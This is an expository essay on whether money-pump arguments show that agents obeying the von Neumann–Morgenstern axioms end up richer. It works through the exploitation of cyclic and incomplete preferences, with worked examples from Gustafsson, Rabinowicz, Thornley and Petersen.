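# Money pumps and the cost of expected-value maximisation: does exploitability by itself favour utility-maximising agents?

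## Utility-maximising agents, money pumps and the question of wealth

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must have the structure described by expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. On that theory, each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational agent prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. People often extend the argument to wealth, reasoning that if agents with any other kind of preferences lose money through such trades, agents that maximise expected utility should end up richer. This extension needs further assumptions about how often such trades arise and how much it costs to be consistent.

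### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its modern foundation in their 1944 book on game theory. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto had held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices no better than 100, 0 and −8, and it makes no sense to multiply such arbitrary numbers by probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this problem, as Frank Ramsey had in 1926, by looking at choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

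X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y that it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y that it likes X at least as much as Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on preferences over lotteries.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two lotteries, ties included. | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | Someone who neither prefers an apple to an orange, nor the orange to the apple, nor is indifferent, breaks it. |
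| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain. | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, likes tea at least as much as milk. |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing. |
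| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z | Someone who would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, for a chance of two candy bars instead of one breaks it. |

The fruit and candy-bar examples come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that tries to defend all four axioms with money pumps. Completeness permits indifference, which any small improvement to one of the options would break, but forbids a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives some such improvements. The textbook also lists a fifth condition, that two lotteries with the same final prizes at the same odds are equally good however many stages they have. Gustafsson treats this as part of the ordinary algebra of lotteries.

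Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to every outcome, such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The expected utility of X, EU(X), is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of X and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities.

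Utilities can be derived from preferences. For the drinker of tea, coffee and milk, we can set the utility of milk at 0 and that of tea at 1, then vary the odds of a lottery between tea and milk until the drinker is indifferent between the lottery and a sure cup of coffee. If this happens at a one-in-five chance of tea, the utility of coffee is ⅕ × 1 + ⅘ × 0 = ⅕. The same procedure gives the utility of every other drink. Given these utilities, the drinker must prefer a one-in-four chance of tea (otherwise milk) to the sure coffee. Only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

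The theorem shows that a set of preferences obeys the axioms exactly when some utility function represents it. If a person breaks the axioms, the theorem implies only that no such function exists for their preferences. It doesn't involve trades, losses or an adversary, but popular versions of the argument tend to combine it with the threat of exploitation. *On The Independence Axiom* sketches the usual version: the theorem proves that rational agents must maximise expected utility, anyone who breaks the axioms can become a money pump, nobody wants to be one, so everyone must maximise. The second claim is what makes this persuasive, and it needs its own argument.

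### Maximising as a pattern and as a procedure

The word "maximise" covers two things that require very different amounts of resources. An agent's choices may fit some utility function, or the agent may score the outcomes, weight each score by the outcome's probability and pick the option with the highest sum. Here, a utility-maximising agent is one whose choices fit a utility function, whether or not it calculates anything, and expected-value calculation is the explicit procedure of scoring and weighting.

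The theorem concerns only the pattern of an agent's choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that von Neumann's method applies the usual principle in reverse. The theorist works out an agent's desires from its choices, rather than using beliefs and desires to work out what to choose. The resulting utilities describe the agent, much as degrees describe the warmth of a room. The agent need not have these numbers in its head, so one that acted from fixed habits could satisfy every axiom without calculating anything.

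The procedure an agent used to decide also cannot be recovered from the pattern of its choices. This loss of information is MacIver's (2021) main complaint about the theorem in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*. Conversely, an agent that tries to maximise expected utility may not be a maximiser in the theorem's sense, because calculation errors that vary from one occasion to the next can produce choices that no utility function fits.

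A claim about patterns of preference is easily confused with advice to calculate expected utilities. Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, reads the theorem as showing that one accepts the four premises if and only if one maximises expected utility. Grilo finds all four self-evident and cannot see how anyone could reject maximisation in principle. This is a fair reading of the theorem as a statement about patterns of preference, but the theorem does not cover how a creature with limited time and memory should arrive at its choices, so treating it as advice to calculate goes well beyond it.

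### Utility and money

Utility is also distinct from money, though people may confuse the two because of the name "money pump". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which an agent chooses a sure £100 over a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and nothing otherwise. The lottery pays £200 on average. Suppose that for this agent £0 has utility 0, £100 has utility 1 and £1,000 has utility 4. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the sure sum's utility of 1, so refusing the lottery maximises expected utility. The agent has passed up £100 of average winnings without breaking any axiom. No one has pumped it either, since it gave up a chance of more money in return for certainty, which it wants.

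Maximising expected money can itself make bankruptcy almost certain. The same textbook gives the example of an investor who puts everything into a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back tenfold and otherwise fails, and who repeats this until the money runs out. Each round doubles the investor's expected wealth. After ten rounds, expected wealth has grown about a thousandfold, but the chance of having avoided bankruptcy is roughly one in ten million.

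The four axioms do not require an agent to want money. An agent that consistently preferred having less of it could satisfy them all and coherently give its savings away. Gustafsson explicitly says that freely losing money is not irrational for someone who does not prefer having more of it. A money pump can use anything else the agent cares about in place of money.

### How a pump works

Gustafsson's opening example, which he adapts from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, shows how a money pump works. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean,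 who knows these preferences, charges him $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship. The candidate ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

An agent is exploitable if some possible series of offers would leave it with a sure loss by its own preferences. The candidate's loss is sure because, whatever happens next, the candidate would prefer the same contract without having lost the $60. A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Exploitation is the special case in which someone else collects what the agent loses. Accepting all three swaps is a dominated strategy because the candidate could have refused them all, got the same post and kept the $60. It would still be dominated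 if the fees had been destroyed instead of paid to the dean.

The candidate had to accept each offer, taken by itself, because at every stage the new contract minus $20 was preferable to the old one. A pump is forcing when the agent's preferences require every losing step in this way. A different candidate might have a preferential gap between the full and the assistant professorship that a difference of $20 does not close. The dean offers to swap the full professorship for the assistant one at no charge, and then to swap it back for $20. This candidate may accept both offers without ever choosing something less preferred than the alternative at hand, and would then have the original contract and $20 less. But the candidate could also refuse at either stage without acting against any preference. A pump like this, in which the preferences permit the loss without requiring it, is non-forcing.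 Gustafsson points out that the scheme is also a poor one for the dean, who may end up having only exchanged one contract for another.

If they knew the dean's whole plan, even the first candidate could avoid exploitation by taking the first swap and declining the second. Gustafsson counts a money pump as compelling only if it works on an agent who knows every offer in advance, because losing to a better-informed trader is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. Much of the technical literature consists of attempts to build pumps that meet this standard.

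### From exploitability to wealth

In the forum post *Money pumping*, Stuart Armstrong concluded that using alternative decision theories "is bad for your wealth". Reaching that conclusion from the axioms takes four steps.

1. An agent that breaks an axiom can be offered trades that bring it a sure loss.
2. Such offers arise often enough to matter, and the agent accepts them.
3. Complying with the axioms costs less than the losses it prevents.
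4. So compliance makes the agent richer.

Step 1 concerns possible situations, while steps 2 to 4 concern actual ones, so an argument could fully establish step 1 without supporting the others.

Gustafsson's book shows how wide the gap is, since he says outright that his argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences, like the candidate's, are likely to have bad effects. His main premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. A further premise extends the verdict from the pump to everyday life. It holds that if certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. The rationale is that there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether someone is rational cannot depend on whether a crooked dean happens to turn up. Given this premise, neither the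 likelihood of a pump nor the size of the loss matters, since losing a single penny would be enough to show that the preferences are irrational.

These premises are sensible for a theory of rationality, but they don't help someone who wants to know which agents end up rich, because that depends on how often agents are exploited and how much they lose. Even the first step is weak on continuity, where Gustafsson claims only an argument that is almost a money pump, because the exploiter must accept an arbitrarily small chance of having to hand something over.

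Step 2 needs empirical evidence. There must be people or processes that find the inconsistency, can profit from it and keep coming back, and the victim must fail to notice. Gustafsson considers a sceptical suggestion from Etchart that competition between exploiters would drive down the price each could charge. He replies that competition would shrink each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. That may be right, but it leaves open how much they would lose. In the discussion below *Money pumping*, one participant grants that people abandon the axioms and "are only moderately exploited".

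Step 3 compares costs. Let L be the average loss when a pump succeeds, f the fraction of decisions in which one does, and k the extra cost per decision of staying consistent. If the two ways of deciding are otherwise equal, compliance is worthwhile only when f × L is greater than k. Suppose that a trick like the dean's costs its victim $60 and succeeds once in a thousand decisions. The expected loss is then six cents a decision, so a method of avoiding it is not worthwhile if it takes more than six cents' worth of time, effort or information. The figures are invented, but the same comparison applies generally. It leaves room for the objection that consistent expected-value calculation itself takes substantial resources, and that a shortcut, meaning a low-effort decision rule that does not compute expected utility and may break the axioms in some cases, could cost less overall even though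 it is sometimes exploitable. The strength of this objection depends on the distinction between pattern and procedure. If an agent can achieve the pattern with little effort, through good habits or a narrow range of choices, k is small and the objection is weak.

The conclusion, step 4, is subject to any uncertainty in steps 2 and 3, and it also assumes something about what the agent wants. Wealth data are relevant only if "richer" means richer in money, but a maximiser's utility need not track money. The cautious agent who took the sure £100 and an agent who takes the £200 gamble every time may both satisfy every axiom, but over many such choices with small stakes, the cautious agent will very probably end up with less money.

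## Transitivity: how cyclic preferences are exploited

The most direct way to violate transitivity is to have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who takes sugar in coffee. Let A be a cup with one lump, B a cup with two and C a cup with three. The drinker wants to eat less sugar and cannot taste a difference of one lump, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But he has a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump and three, so he prefers C to A. In symbols, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

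Cycles can also come from a sensible-looking rule. Suppose someone compares flats on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever flat wins on at least two. If the flats rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on location, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Three cents round the circle

A trader can pump the coffee drinker just as the dean pumped the job candidate. If the drinker pays a cent for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, he ends up with his original one-lump cup and is three cents poorer. A hundred rounds would cost him $3.

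The pump assumes that whenever the drinker prefers one option to another, he would still prefer it at some price, perhaps a tiny one. Otherwise he could escape by preferring never to pay. If even the smallest coin is too much, Gustafsson lets the trader ask for a small chance of a payment instead, which makes the drinker's loss uncertain but still exposes the trader to no risk.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the original version, the story of the three academic posts, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. In the story, the department head charges $25 a swap, and the story breaks off as he proposes a third swap. This was their second argument against cyclic preferences. Their first was that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and that a person with cyclic preferences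 cannot make one, because whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether they meant the story to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

### Seeing the trades coming

The drinker loses his three cents because he judges each offer as if it were the last. Making a plan does not necessarily help. Suppose, as most of the literature does for simplicity, that the first two swaps are free and the last costs a cent, leaving him with A−, which is A with a cent less. The drinker might decide at the start that B would be a reasonable result, since no cup is better than all the others, and accept two swaps to get it. By the third offer, A is no longer available, and he pays the cent because he prefers A− to B.

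He failed to use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices and using those predictions to decide the earlier ones. He would accept the third offer, because he prefers A− to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, while refusing it would leave him with C, which he prefers, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer would then leave him with C, which he prefers to his original cup, A. He would therefore make the first swap and stop, as would a candidate who knew the dean's whole plan.

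Rabinowicz (2000) showed in *Money pump with foresight* that a persistent trader can still exploit this drinker. The trader has three turns and repeats any offer that the drinker refuses. If the drinker refuses C at the first turn, he will accept it at the second and swap it for B at the third. If he accepts C at the first turn, he can either take B at the second and A− at the third, or delay and finish with B. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts all three trades even though he foresees that he will end up with A−.

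In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to repair a weakness in this reasoning. The prediction that refusing the first offer leads to B depends on the drinker choosing rationally afterwards. But refusing that offer would be irrational by his own standards, so if he found that he had refused it, he would have some reason to doubt that his later choices would be rational. In their replacement, the Upfront Money Pump, the payment comes first, and the dealing ends as soon as the drinker accepts a swap.

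| Offer | If the drinker accepts | If he refuses | What he would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He pays a cent and keeps A | He gets offer 2 | Accept: refusing leads to B, and he prefers A− to B |
| 2 | He swaps A for B | He gets offer 3 | Accept: refusing leads to C, and he prefers B to C |
| 3 | He swaps A for C | He keeps A | Accept: he prefers C to A |

The last column is easiest to follow from the bottom up. The drinker immediately pays a cent for a cup he already had, and the trader never has to make offers 2 and 3.

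This pump works even if the drinker would not trust himself after a mistake. Suppose that refusing offer 1 were rational. He would then still be rational, and still trust himself, at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, he would still be rational at offer 3 and would take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 cannot be rational, and he would take B. He also prefers A− to B, so refusing offer 1 cannot be rational either.

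The loss can be as large as the trader likes, provided that a cent never changes the drinker's mind, however much he has already paid. In the version that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call ruinous, the drinker is first offered the chance to keep A for $1,000,000.02. If he refuses, he is offered B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on, cycling through A, B and C until he reaches C for one cent. He prefers each offer to the next, even though it costs a cent more, so he accepts the first. The scheme is unlikely to work in practice because the drinker must know about and believe about a hundred million offers, but this is no objection to the argument about rationality.

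One reply is that the drinker cannot make his later self keep A, so paying the cent is reasonable. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is reasonable given the drinker's preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves, because the cycle is the only reason the drinker cannot rely on himself to keep A.

### Stopping, and sticking to a plan

A person could also stop trading. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes a reply by the philosopher Frederic Schick, in which the professor notices the pattern after a couple of swaps and refuses to trade again. Against a trader who takes a cent at a time, this limits the loss to about one round, and researchers have found that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. Refusing further trades does not help in the Upfront Money Pump, where the only payment comes before there is anything to notice.

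We also need to explain why the drinker would turn down a swap, since under his cyclic preferences he prefers the cup on offer to the one in his hand. Either he has changed his preferences, and so escaped by giving up the cycle, or he must be acting on something other than his preference between the two cups.

The philosopher Edward McClennen's answer is resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even where one would have chosen differently without it. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute drinker plans at the start to refuse all three offers. He turns down C at the third offer, although he prefers it to A, and finishes with A and all his money.

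Whether he is rational to do so depends on decision-tree separability. Under this principle, a choice's rationality depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on earlier offers or plans. Backward induction relies on it to predict the drinker's third choice from his preference between A and C alone. Gustafsson defends the principle by asking what a resolute agent is supposed to be doing when it turns down C. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all.

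If the drinker refuses C while preferring it, he acts against his all-things-considered preference. A defender could say that the plan serves his ends, since without it he would have finished with A−. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies at the third offer, when the alternative to A is C rather than A−. If the plan instead changes the drinker's preferences so that he no longer wants C, he has escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences, and the argument's conclusion was that he should give them up.

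The plan might make him unable to accept C, as the ropes made Odysseus unable to steer for the Sirens, but binding oneself in this way is an extra option that the original problem did not contain. Gustafsson says that if we add this option, we can also price it high enough to make it unattractive. He makes the same point about paying to change one's preferences.

In two of the six answers, the drinker cares about keeping to his plan, either as a separate second-order preference or as part of the outcome, so that he prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it". Gustafsson doubts that it is rational to care about this for its own sake, because by the third offer the plan has no further use, and wanting to honour it is like wanting to justify a sunk cost. Under the mildest form of resoluteness, an agent keeps to a plan only as long as he does not prefer to depart from it, so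 it cannot help a drinker who prefers C. It matters more when an agent cannot rank the options, as does the philosopher Elliott Thornley's policy of not choosing anything worse than an option already refused.

These objections are good if only an agent's present preferences can give it reasons to act, which is close to separability. Someone who thinks a plan can itself be a reason will not accept them. The objections concern whether the resolute drinker is rational, and he keeps his cent even if he isn't. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. He denies only that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks the rationality of actions is a local matter. He also questions whether exploitability must be proof of irrationality. For an agent that wants to stay rich, Gustafsson's most troubling objection is his remark about the price of the mast, since commitment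 protects wealth only if it costs less than the pump would take.

### Choosing at random

Peter Fishburn, who developed a theory of utility that allows cycles, offered a different way to choose among the three cups, which is to draw lots. Suppose that the drinker's three preferences are equally strong, and score a preferred cup +1 and a less preferred one −1. An equal lottery over A, B and C then compares with a sure cup of A as follows:

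⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × (+1) = 0

The zero is for A against itself, the −1 for A against B, and the +1 for A against C. The sums for B and C are also zero, so the drinker does not prefer any of the cups to the lottery. If some of his preferences are stronger than others, different odds make the sums zero. The lottery is therefore a stable choice for him, even though for each cup there is another he prefers.

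The difficulty is that he will prefer another cup to the one he gets from the lottery. One of Gustafsson's pumps exploits this. He designed it against self-regulation, a policy that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from all the possible results. In the Upfront Money Pump, it refuses to pay for A because it would never have picked A− with A available. Ahmed adds that such an agent escapes exploitation even if backward induction shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson dismisses this as irrelevant to what rationality requires, but it would matter a good deal to which agents lose money.

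In Gustafsson's reply, the drinker holds a ticket that gives him a one-in-three chance each of A, B or C. The trader offers to take a cent now and leave him alone. If the drinker refuses, the draw takes place and the trader offers to swap the cup he drew for one he prefers, for two cents: C if he has A, A if he has B, and B if he has C. He would accept in each case. Refusing therefore gives him an equal chance of each cup less two cents, while paying now gives him the same chances less one cent. So he pays a cent for a ticket he could have kept for free. Self-regulation does not prevent this, because he cannot avoid both results, even though he would not have picked either over the free ticket. The lottery protects him only if he is also committed to keeping whatever he draws.

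### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Transitivity can fail without a circle of strict preferences. Suppose the drinker stops worrying about sugar and cares only about taste. He is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but he still prefers three lumps to one. The Upfront Money Pump fails here, because it needs a strict preference at every step.

Adding a cent to break each tie would produce a strict cycle if, whenever he was indifferent between two cups, he preferred either one to the other with a cent less. But requiring him to have these preferences assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1, while preferring the free Boston trip to the $1 one. Those preferences are also intransitive. Gustafsson answers that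 indifference that persists despite a small cost behaves like a preferential gap, so a money pump for gaps would work on someone who has it.

His own construction, published in 2010, avoids the problem by using gambles. Each gamble is a ticket for a cup of coffee, and which cup it gives depends on whether a red, blue or green ball is drawn.

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
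| Y | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Z | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

On red, X gives three lumps and Y gives one, and the drinker prefers three. On blue and green, the cups differ by a single lump, and he is indifferent between them. X is better in one case and no worse in the others, so he should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, he prefers Y to Z, because of green, and Z to X, because of blue. His preferences among the tickets form a strict cycle, so the trader can run the Upfront Money Pump on the tickets instead of the cups.

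The construction needs only the principle that a gamble is preferable if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case. This principle is hard to reject, and the usual counterexamples to transitivity do not conflict with it. If the three colours are equally likely, the tickets give the same odds of the same cups, so the drinker pays to swap one lottery for another with identical odds. Gustafsson's full case for transitivity also relies on completeness, since he has to rule out chains whose ends the agent cannot rank.

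### A single choice among three

Some philosophers prefer to make the argument without the trader. In a 2013 article, as Levy recounts, Gustafsson called the sequence of trades unnecessary drama. The underlying fault appears when the professor must choose once among all three posts, because whichever he chooses, he prefers another, as Davidson and colleagues had already observed. Foresight and resoluteness cannot help him, because there are no later offers.

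Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options do not determine what someone prefers among three. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather go mountaineering than stay at home, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. Maurice thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Offered all three, he may happily go to Rome, which looks cultured rather than cowardly.

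If we could always redescribe options to remove a cycle, nobody's preferences would ever be cyclic and the transitivity requirement would be empty. For example, one could say that Maurice has no cycle because staying at home instead of climbing is a different option from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Levy argues that even someone who must treat the two ways of staying at home as equivalent could see the choice among all three options differently. Piper makes a related objection in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, which argues that Gustafsson wrongly treats intransitive comparisons between pairs as though they could be combined into a ranking of the whole set, as transitive ones can. On this view, a money pump has to be spread out over time, so foresight and resolute choice remain relevant replies.

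Levy and Piper seem right that a ranking of three options does not follow from pairwise preferences alone, but a trader can still exploit Maurice by offering him two options at a time. The professor, who makes a single choice, gets one of the posts and pays no fee. If the argument from the professor's case works, it shows that cyclic preferences are a bad guide to choice, but it gives no reason to expect that people who have them will end up with less money.

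### Short-sighted, foresighted and committed agents

Whether a cyclic agent loses money therefore depends on how it makes decisions as well as on what it prefers. For an agent that starts with A and faces the full series of offers, the outcomes are:

| How the agent chooses | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted: treats each offer as the last | Pays for A | Pays for A | Gets C, pays nothing |
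| Foresighted: uses backward induction | Gets C, pays nothing | Pays for A, if it would trust itself after a mistake | Pays for A |
| Committed: plans to refuse every offer | Keeps A | Keeps A | Keeps A |

The short-sighted agent is safe from the Upfront Money Pump because it sees no reason to pay for a cup it already holds. It refuses the first offer, refuses B, which it likes less than A, and takes C for free. The foresighted agent pays because it looks ahead. A trader with only one scheme would need to know which kind of agent it faced, although repeated offers work on both if the foresighted agent continues to trust itself. The committed agent can keep both its money and its cyclic preferences, which may even be an advantage where intransitive choice is beneficial. To do so, it has to turn down C when it prefers C to A.

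## Completeness: options the agent cannot rank

A trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences because the agent prefers each new option to the last. An agent that cannot rank some pairs of options violates completeness, so no utility function fits its preferences. Much of the case for the other axioms also depends on completeness, since Gustafsson assumes it in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity. If an agent can leave options unranked and still avoid exploitation, exploitability does not favour utility-maximising agents over all others.

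### Ties and gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses two examples to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. In the first, an agent chooses between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, and prefers neither. The agent is indifferent, because adding a bill to one pot would make it prefer that pot, and removing a bill would make it prefer the other. In the second, the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Again it prefers neither, but it may still prefer neither if the egg comes with a dollar more or a dollar less. If so, it has a preferential gap between them. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar less, and B the album, and write ∥ for a gap. Then A ≻ A−, but A ∥ B and A− ∥ B. A large enough sum might still close the gap, though for some gaps no sum may be enough.

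An agent always has to choose something, but its choices need not reveal a ranking. If it picks the egg today and the album tomorrow, it could be indifferent between them or have a gap, and we would need to add a dollar to one of them to find out which. Gustafsson therefore makes insensitivity to small changes part of his definition of a gap. If we merely relabelled a utility-maximising agent's ties as gaps, it would be no more exploitable than before, and completeness would have no practical content.

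Economists have looked for ways to detect incomplete preferences from real choices. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows for options that a person cannot compare. They show that, with suitable outside variation, even aggregate data can be enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

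### A pump that only permits the loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang described the simplest pump for gaps in 1997. It has the same form as the dean's scheme against a candidate who cannot rank two posts. The agent has the egg and knows in advance what the trader will offer. The trader will first offer to swap the egg for the album and, if the agent accepts, will then offer to swap them back for a one-dollar fee. The agent may accept both offers and lose a dollar, but the pump is non-forcing because the agent could refuse either offer without going against any preference.

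An agent that picks at random between unranked options can still be exploited. Suppose it tosses a fair coin for every offer, and the trader repeats any offer that it refuses. The chance that it still has the album after n offers of the egg is (½)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten offers. The trader can then start again. As long as a one-dollar difference never lets the agent rank the options, it loses money almost as reliably as the cyclic job candidate, even though its preferences never require it to accept the trades.

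Gustafsson answers that the agent should be cautious and refuse the album. If it accepts, it might finish with the egg and a dollar less, which is worse than the egg, and it cannot finish with anything it prefers to the egg. This caution defeats Chang's pump, but Gustafsson designed a longer one that exploits the same caution. In the longer pump, the agent starts with the egg and knows all four offers in advance, and the dealing ends as soon as it accepts one of them.

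| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What a cautious agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays $1 and keeps the egg | It gets offer 2 | Accept: refusing might cost it $2 and leads to nothing it prefers |
| 2 | It pays $2 and keeps the egg | It gets offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | It swaps the egg for the album | It gets offer 4 | Accept: refusing might leave it with the album and $1 less, and leads to nothing it prefers |
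| 4 | It swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | It keeps the egg | Either |

The reasoning in the last column again runs from the bottom up. At offer 4, the agent cannot rank the egg against the album with a dollar less, so it might take either. It would therefore accept the album at offer 3 out of caution. So offer 2 is effectively a choice between the egg with $2 less and the album, which it cannot rank either. At offer 1, it pays a dollar for the egg to avoid the risk of paying two, although it could have kept the egg for free.

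This pump is forcing for a cautious agent that uses backward induction, and Gustafsson notes that a longer series with larger early payments could make the loss ruinous. But it works only because the agent might either accept or decline offers 2 and 4.

### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley's policy removes that freedom by barring the agent from choosing any option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, the agent may swap the egg for the album, but it then keeps the album, because the egg with a dollar less is worse than the egg it gave up.

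The policy also blocks the four-offer pump. At offer 4, the agent would refuse the album with a dollar less, because it would already have turned down the chance to get the album for free. At offer 2, it would refuse to pay $2 for the egg, because it would already have turned down the chance to pay $1. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to either the egg or the album, at no cost. Neither is worse than the egg with a dollar less, and the egg is better, so the agent refuses offer 1.

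Thornley proves that a policy like this never makes the agent act against its preferences, which makes the policy more attractive. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only by ruling out the option it prefers. Say it prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because X ≻ Y. Transitivity then gives X ≻ Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. But the agent knew that turning down X would leave it with Y or Z, so by backward induction it would have taken X and never reached this choice. The same reasoning works for larger sets of options.

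Petersen (2023) proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if no forcing pump works on it and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit this. The results do not require full transitivity, only that the agent has no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next.

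Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent rules out every plan that it likes less than another available plan, and then any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. It may follow any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. This last condition formalises Thornley's policy. It only narrows the choice among plans that the agent's current preferences permit, so it never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

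Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule is invulnerable when it knows what each plan leads to. The result also holds under uncertainty, but for an agent that simply makes a new plan at each step, it requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this condition. Petersen also shows that backward induction can fail without the condition about earlier points, as we would expect from Gustafsson's four-offer pump.

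### Whether a lost option still matters

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the policy violates decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach should matter. Once the agent has the album and can get the egg for a dollar, it can no longer get the egg for free. Keeping the album is neither better nor worse than buying the egg, so he sees no reason for the agent to rule out either. He had already criticised such a policy in his book as a mild form of resolute choice.

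Thornley answered that resolute choice usually looks bad because it can require people to act against their preferences, as when the coffee drinker refuses a cup he prefers. Thornley's policy never requires this. He also distinguished what rationality requires from what agents will do. Gustafsson may be right that once the agent has the album, it has no reason to care about the lost egg. But an agent disposed to look back keeps its dollar whether or not this is rational, so Gustafsson's objection does little to show that the agent will lose money.

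Gustafsson's case against the policy also assumes that a series of choices cannot be irrational unless one of the choices, or the agent's preferences or beliefs, is irrational. He reports a counterexample from Rabinowicz, in which an agent is torn between two rankings. One puts the album first, then the egg, then the egg with a dollar less. The other puts the egg first, then the egg with a dollar less, then the album. In Chang's pump, each swap is an improvement according to one ranking, but together the two swaps leave the agent worse off according to both. Gustafsson replies that a fault in the whole series cannot guide the agent at any one moment. But an agent that remembers what it has refused can take that fault into account when it chooses.

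Gustafsson also points out that the threat of pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because an agent could avoid them by completing its preferences instead. By the same reasoning, the threat cannot by itself justify completing them, because the agent could adopt the policy instead. The choice between the two depends on the drawbacks of each. Gustafsson thinks completeness is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent needs only a method for ranking any two options when the need arises. It doesn't have to store every ranking, just as a calculator doesn't have to store every sum.

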